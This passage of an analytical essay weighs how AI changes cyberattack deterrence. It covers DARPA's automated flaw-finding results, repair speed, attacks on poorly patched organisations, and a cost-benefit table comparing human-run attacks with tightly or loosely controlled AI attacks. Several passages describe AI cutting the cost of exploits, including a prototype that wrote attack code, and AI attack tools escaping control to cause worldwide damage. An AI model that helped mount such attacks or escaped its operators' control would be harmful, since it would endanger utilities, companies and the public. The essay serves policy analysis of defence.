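### Defence and repair

One reply to the pessimists is that AI also helps defenders, and there is good evidence for it. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 86 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted, up from 37 per cent the year before. They also repaired 68 per cent of the planted flaws. Bahrami and colleagues describe another case, in which Google's AI found a flaw in widely used database software that only attackers had known about, and the fix followed within 48 hours.

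Better defences lower the expected gain from an attack, so they restrain even attackers who do not care about blowback. They could also reach organisations that cannot afford experts. Lohn expects smaller software projects and small infrastructure operators to benefit most from AI that checks old code, because large companies already employ people to do it.

But installing a fix is often the slow part. An update can break other programs or force a company to stop work, so someone has to test it first. AI may speed up those tests, but a hospital still has to agree to restart its machines. Bahrami and colleagues think attackers will keep the advantage for now, because they can run an unrestricted model on their own machines with no one checking, while defenders have to follow purchasing and compliance rules.

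One proposal is to compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Suppose attackers disable 20 systems a day and engineers can restore up to 25, so outages don't accumulate. If AI lets attackers disable 40 a day and engineers restore 30, both sides have improved, but the number of broken systems grows by ten a day and reaches 300 after a month. A series of attacks could therefore do lasting harm even if each one is repairable.

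Backups that work without computers would help, and Dubber and Lazar recommend manual controls for power and water systems. Lohn fears that companies will instead let AI run their equipment, remove the old controls and end up with staff who no longer know how to use them.

Like other kinds of resilience, faster repair also shortens an attacker's own losses, so it gives the attacker less reason to worry about blowback.

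### Wider access and poorly defended victims

Most attackers with little to lose have also lacked skill. Lohn observes that even hostile states and criminals have held back somewhat, whereas terrorists might not hold back but have so far lacked the skill to do much damage. AI could supply some of the missing expertise. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations*, a review based on academic abstracts, describes a prototype that turned published descriptions of software flaws into working attack code for about a dollar each. It concludes that AI favours attackers in the short term, but that defenders could partly offset that advantage.

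Most new users would be ordinary criminals who need a working Internet to get paid, so the danger comes from the few who don't need one. Suppose one capable group in a thousand would be willing to damage the Internet as a whole. With 500 capable groups in the world, there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one is willing. With 20,000, it is almost certain, even if AI makes no one more reckless. Such a group would still have to succeed, though, and bringing down routing or the domain name system is far harder than breaking into a company.

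Individual companies are much more exposed. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) describe "trailing-edge organisations", which run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent required proof of identity beyond a password. Large companies can be just as slow. In 2017 the American credit agency Equifax left one system without a critical update for months, and hackers stole the records of about 148 million people. An audit years earlier had identified weaknesses in how the company handled updates.

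Murphy and Stone think many such organisations have escaped because skilled hackers were scarce and had better targets. AI can make these organisations profitable to attack. If a hacker expects to make 2,000 dollars from a small company but the attack takes 5,000 dollars' worth of work, the company is safe without doing anything. If AI cuts the cost to 100 dollars, the hacker makes a profit of 1,900 dollars and can repeat the attack against thousands of similar companies.

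They also expect more attackers to take the risk because AI makes attribution harder. In reply to the suggestion that attackers hold back to avoid provoking governments, they point out that such restraint gets harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, a problem ransomware gangs already have.

Dependence never gave these organisations much protection. They include some of the small utilities that supply water and power, so an attack that takes little effort against a weak target could still seriously harm a town.

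### The inequality with an AI attacker

In the original inequality, an attack is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds retaliation, reputational harm and blowback combined. AI can change every term. In the invented example below, success is worth 40 to any attacker. The effort of mounting an attack counts as 5 if people do the work and 1 with AI, and G is the expected gain minus that effort. Retaliation and reputational harm count as 4, or 3 with AI because attribution is harder.

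The planned damage falls only on the victim, but the attack may escape and do 1,000 in damage around the world. A high-stake state would bear 10 per cent of that, or 100, and a low-stake group 0.5 per cent, or 5.

| Attacker and method | Chance of success | Gain (G) | Retaliation and reputation (R + N) | Chance of escape | Blowback (s × D) | Total cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
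| High-stake state, people | 50% | 15 | 4 | 15% | 15 | 19 | No |
| High-stake state, loosely controlled AI | 75% | 29 | 3 | 30% | 30 | 33 | No |
| The same, but the state underestimates the chance of escape | 75% | 29 | 3 | 15% (expected) | 15 | 18 | It seems to |
| High-stake state, tightly controlled AI | 75% | 29 | 3 | 2% | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| The same AI against stronger defences | 10% | 3 | 3 | 2% | 2 | 5 | No |
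| Low-stake group, people | 5% | −3 | 4 | 15% | 0.75 | 4.75 | No |
| Low-stake group, loosely controlled AI | 40% | 15 | 3 | 30% | 1.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| The same AI against stronger defences | 10% | 3 | 3 | 30% | 1.5 | 4.5 | No |

A state that knows its AI may escape has good reason not to use it, even though the gain has nearly doubled. With these numbers, it holds back if it thinks the chance of escape is above 26 per cent. If it wrongly expects the AI to be no more likely to escape than a human-run attack, it attacks and loses 4 on average. Tight control removes most of the blowback, so the attack is worthwhile even for a state that depends heavily on the Internet.

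Blowback does little to deter the low-stake group. Even if the AI were certain to escape, the group would lose 5 from the damage and 3 from retaliation and harm to its reputation, well below its gain of 15. It held back before because it lacked skill, and AI supplies enough skill to make the attack worthwhile. Defenders can still stop the group by pushing its chance of success below about 14 per cent, which will be hardest at organisations that install updates months late.
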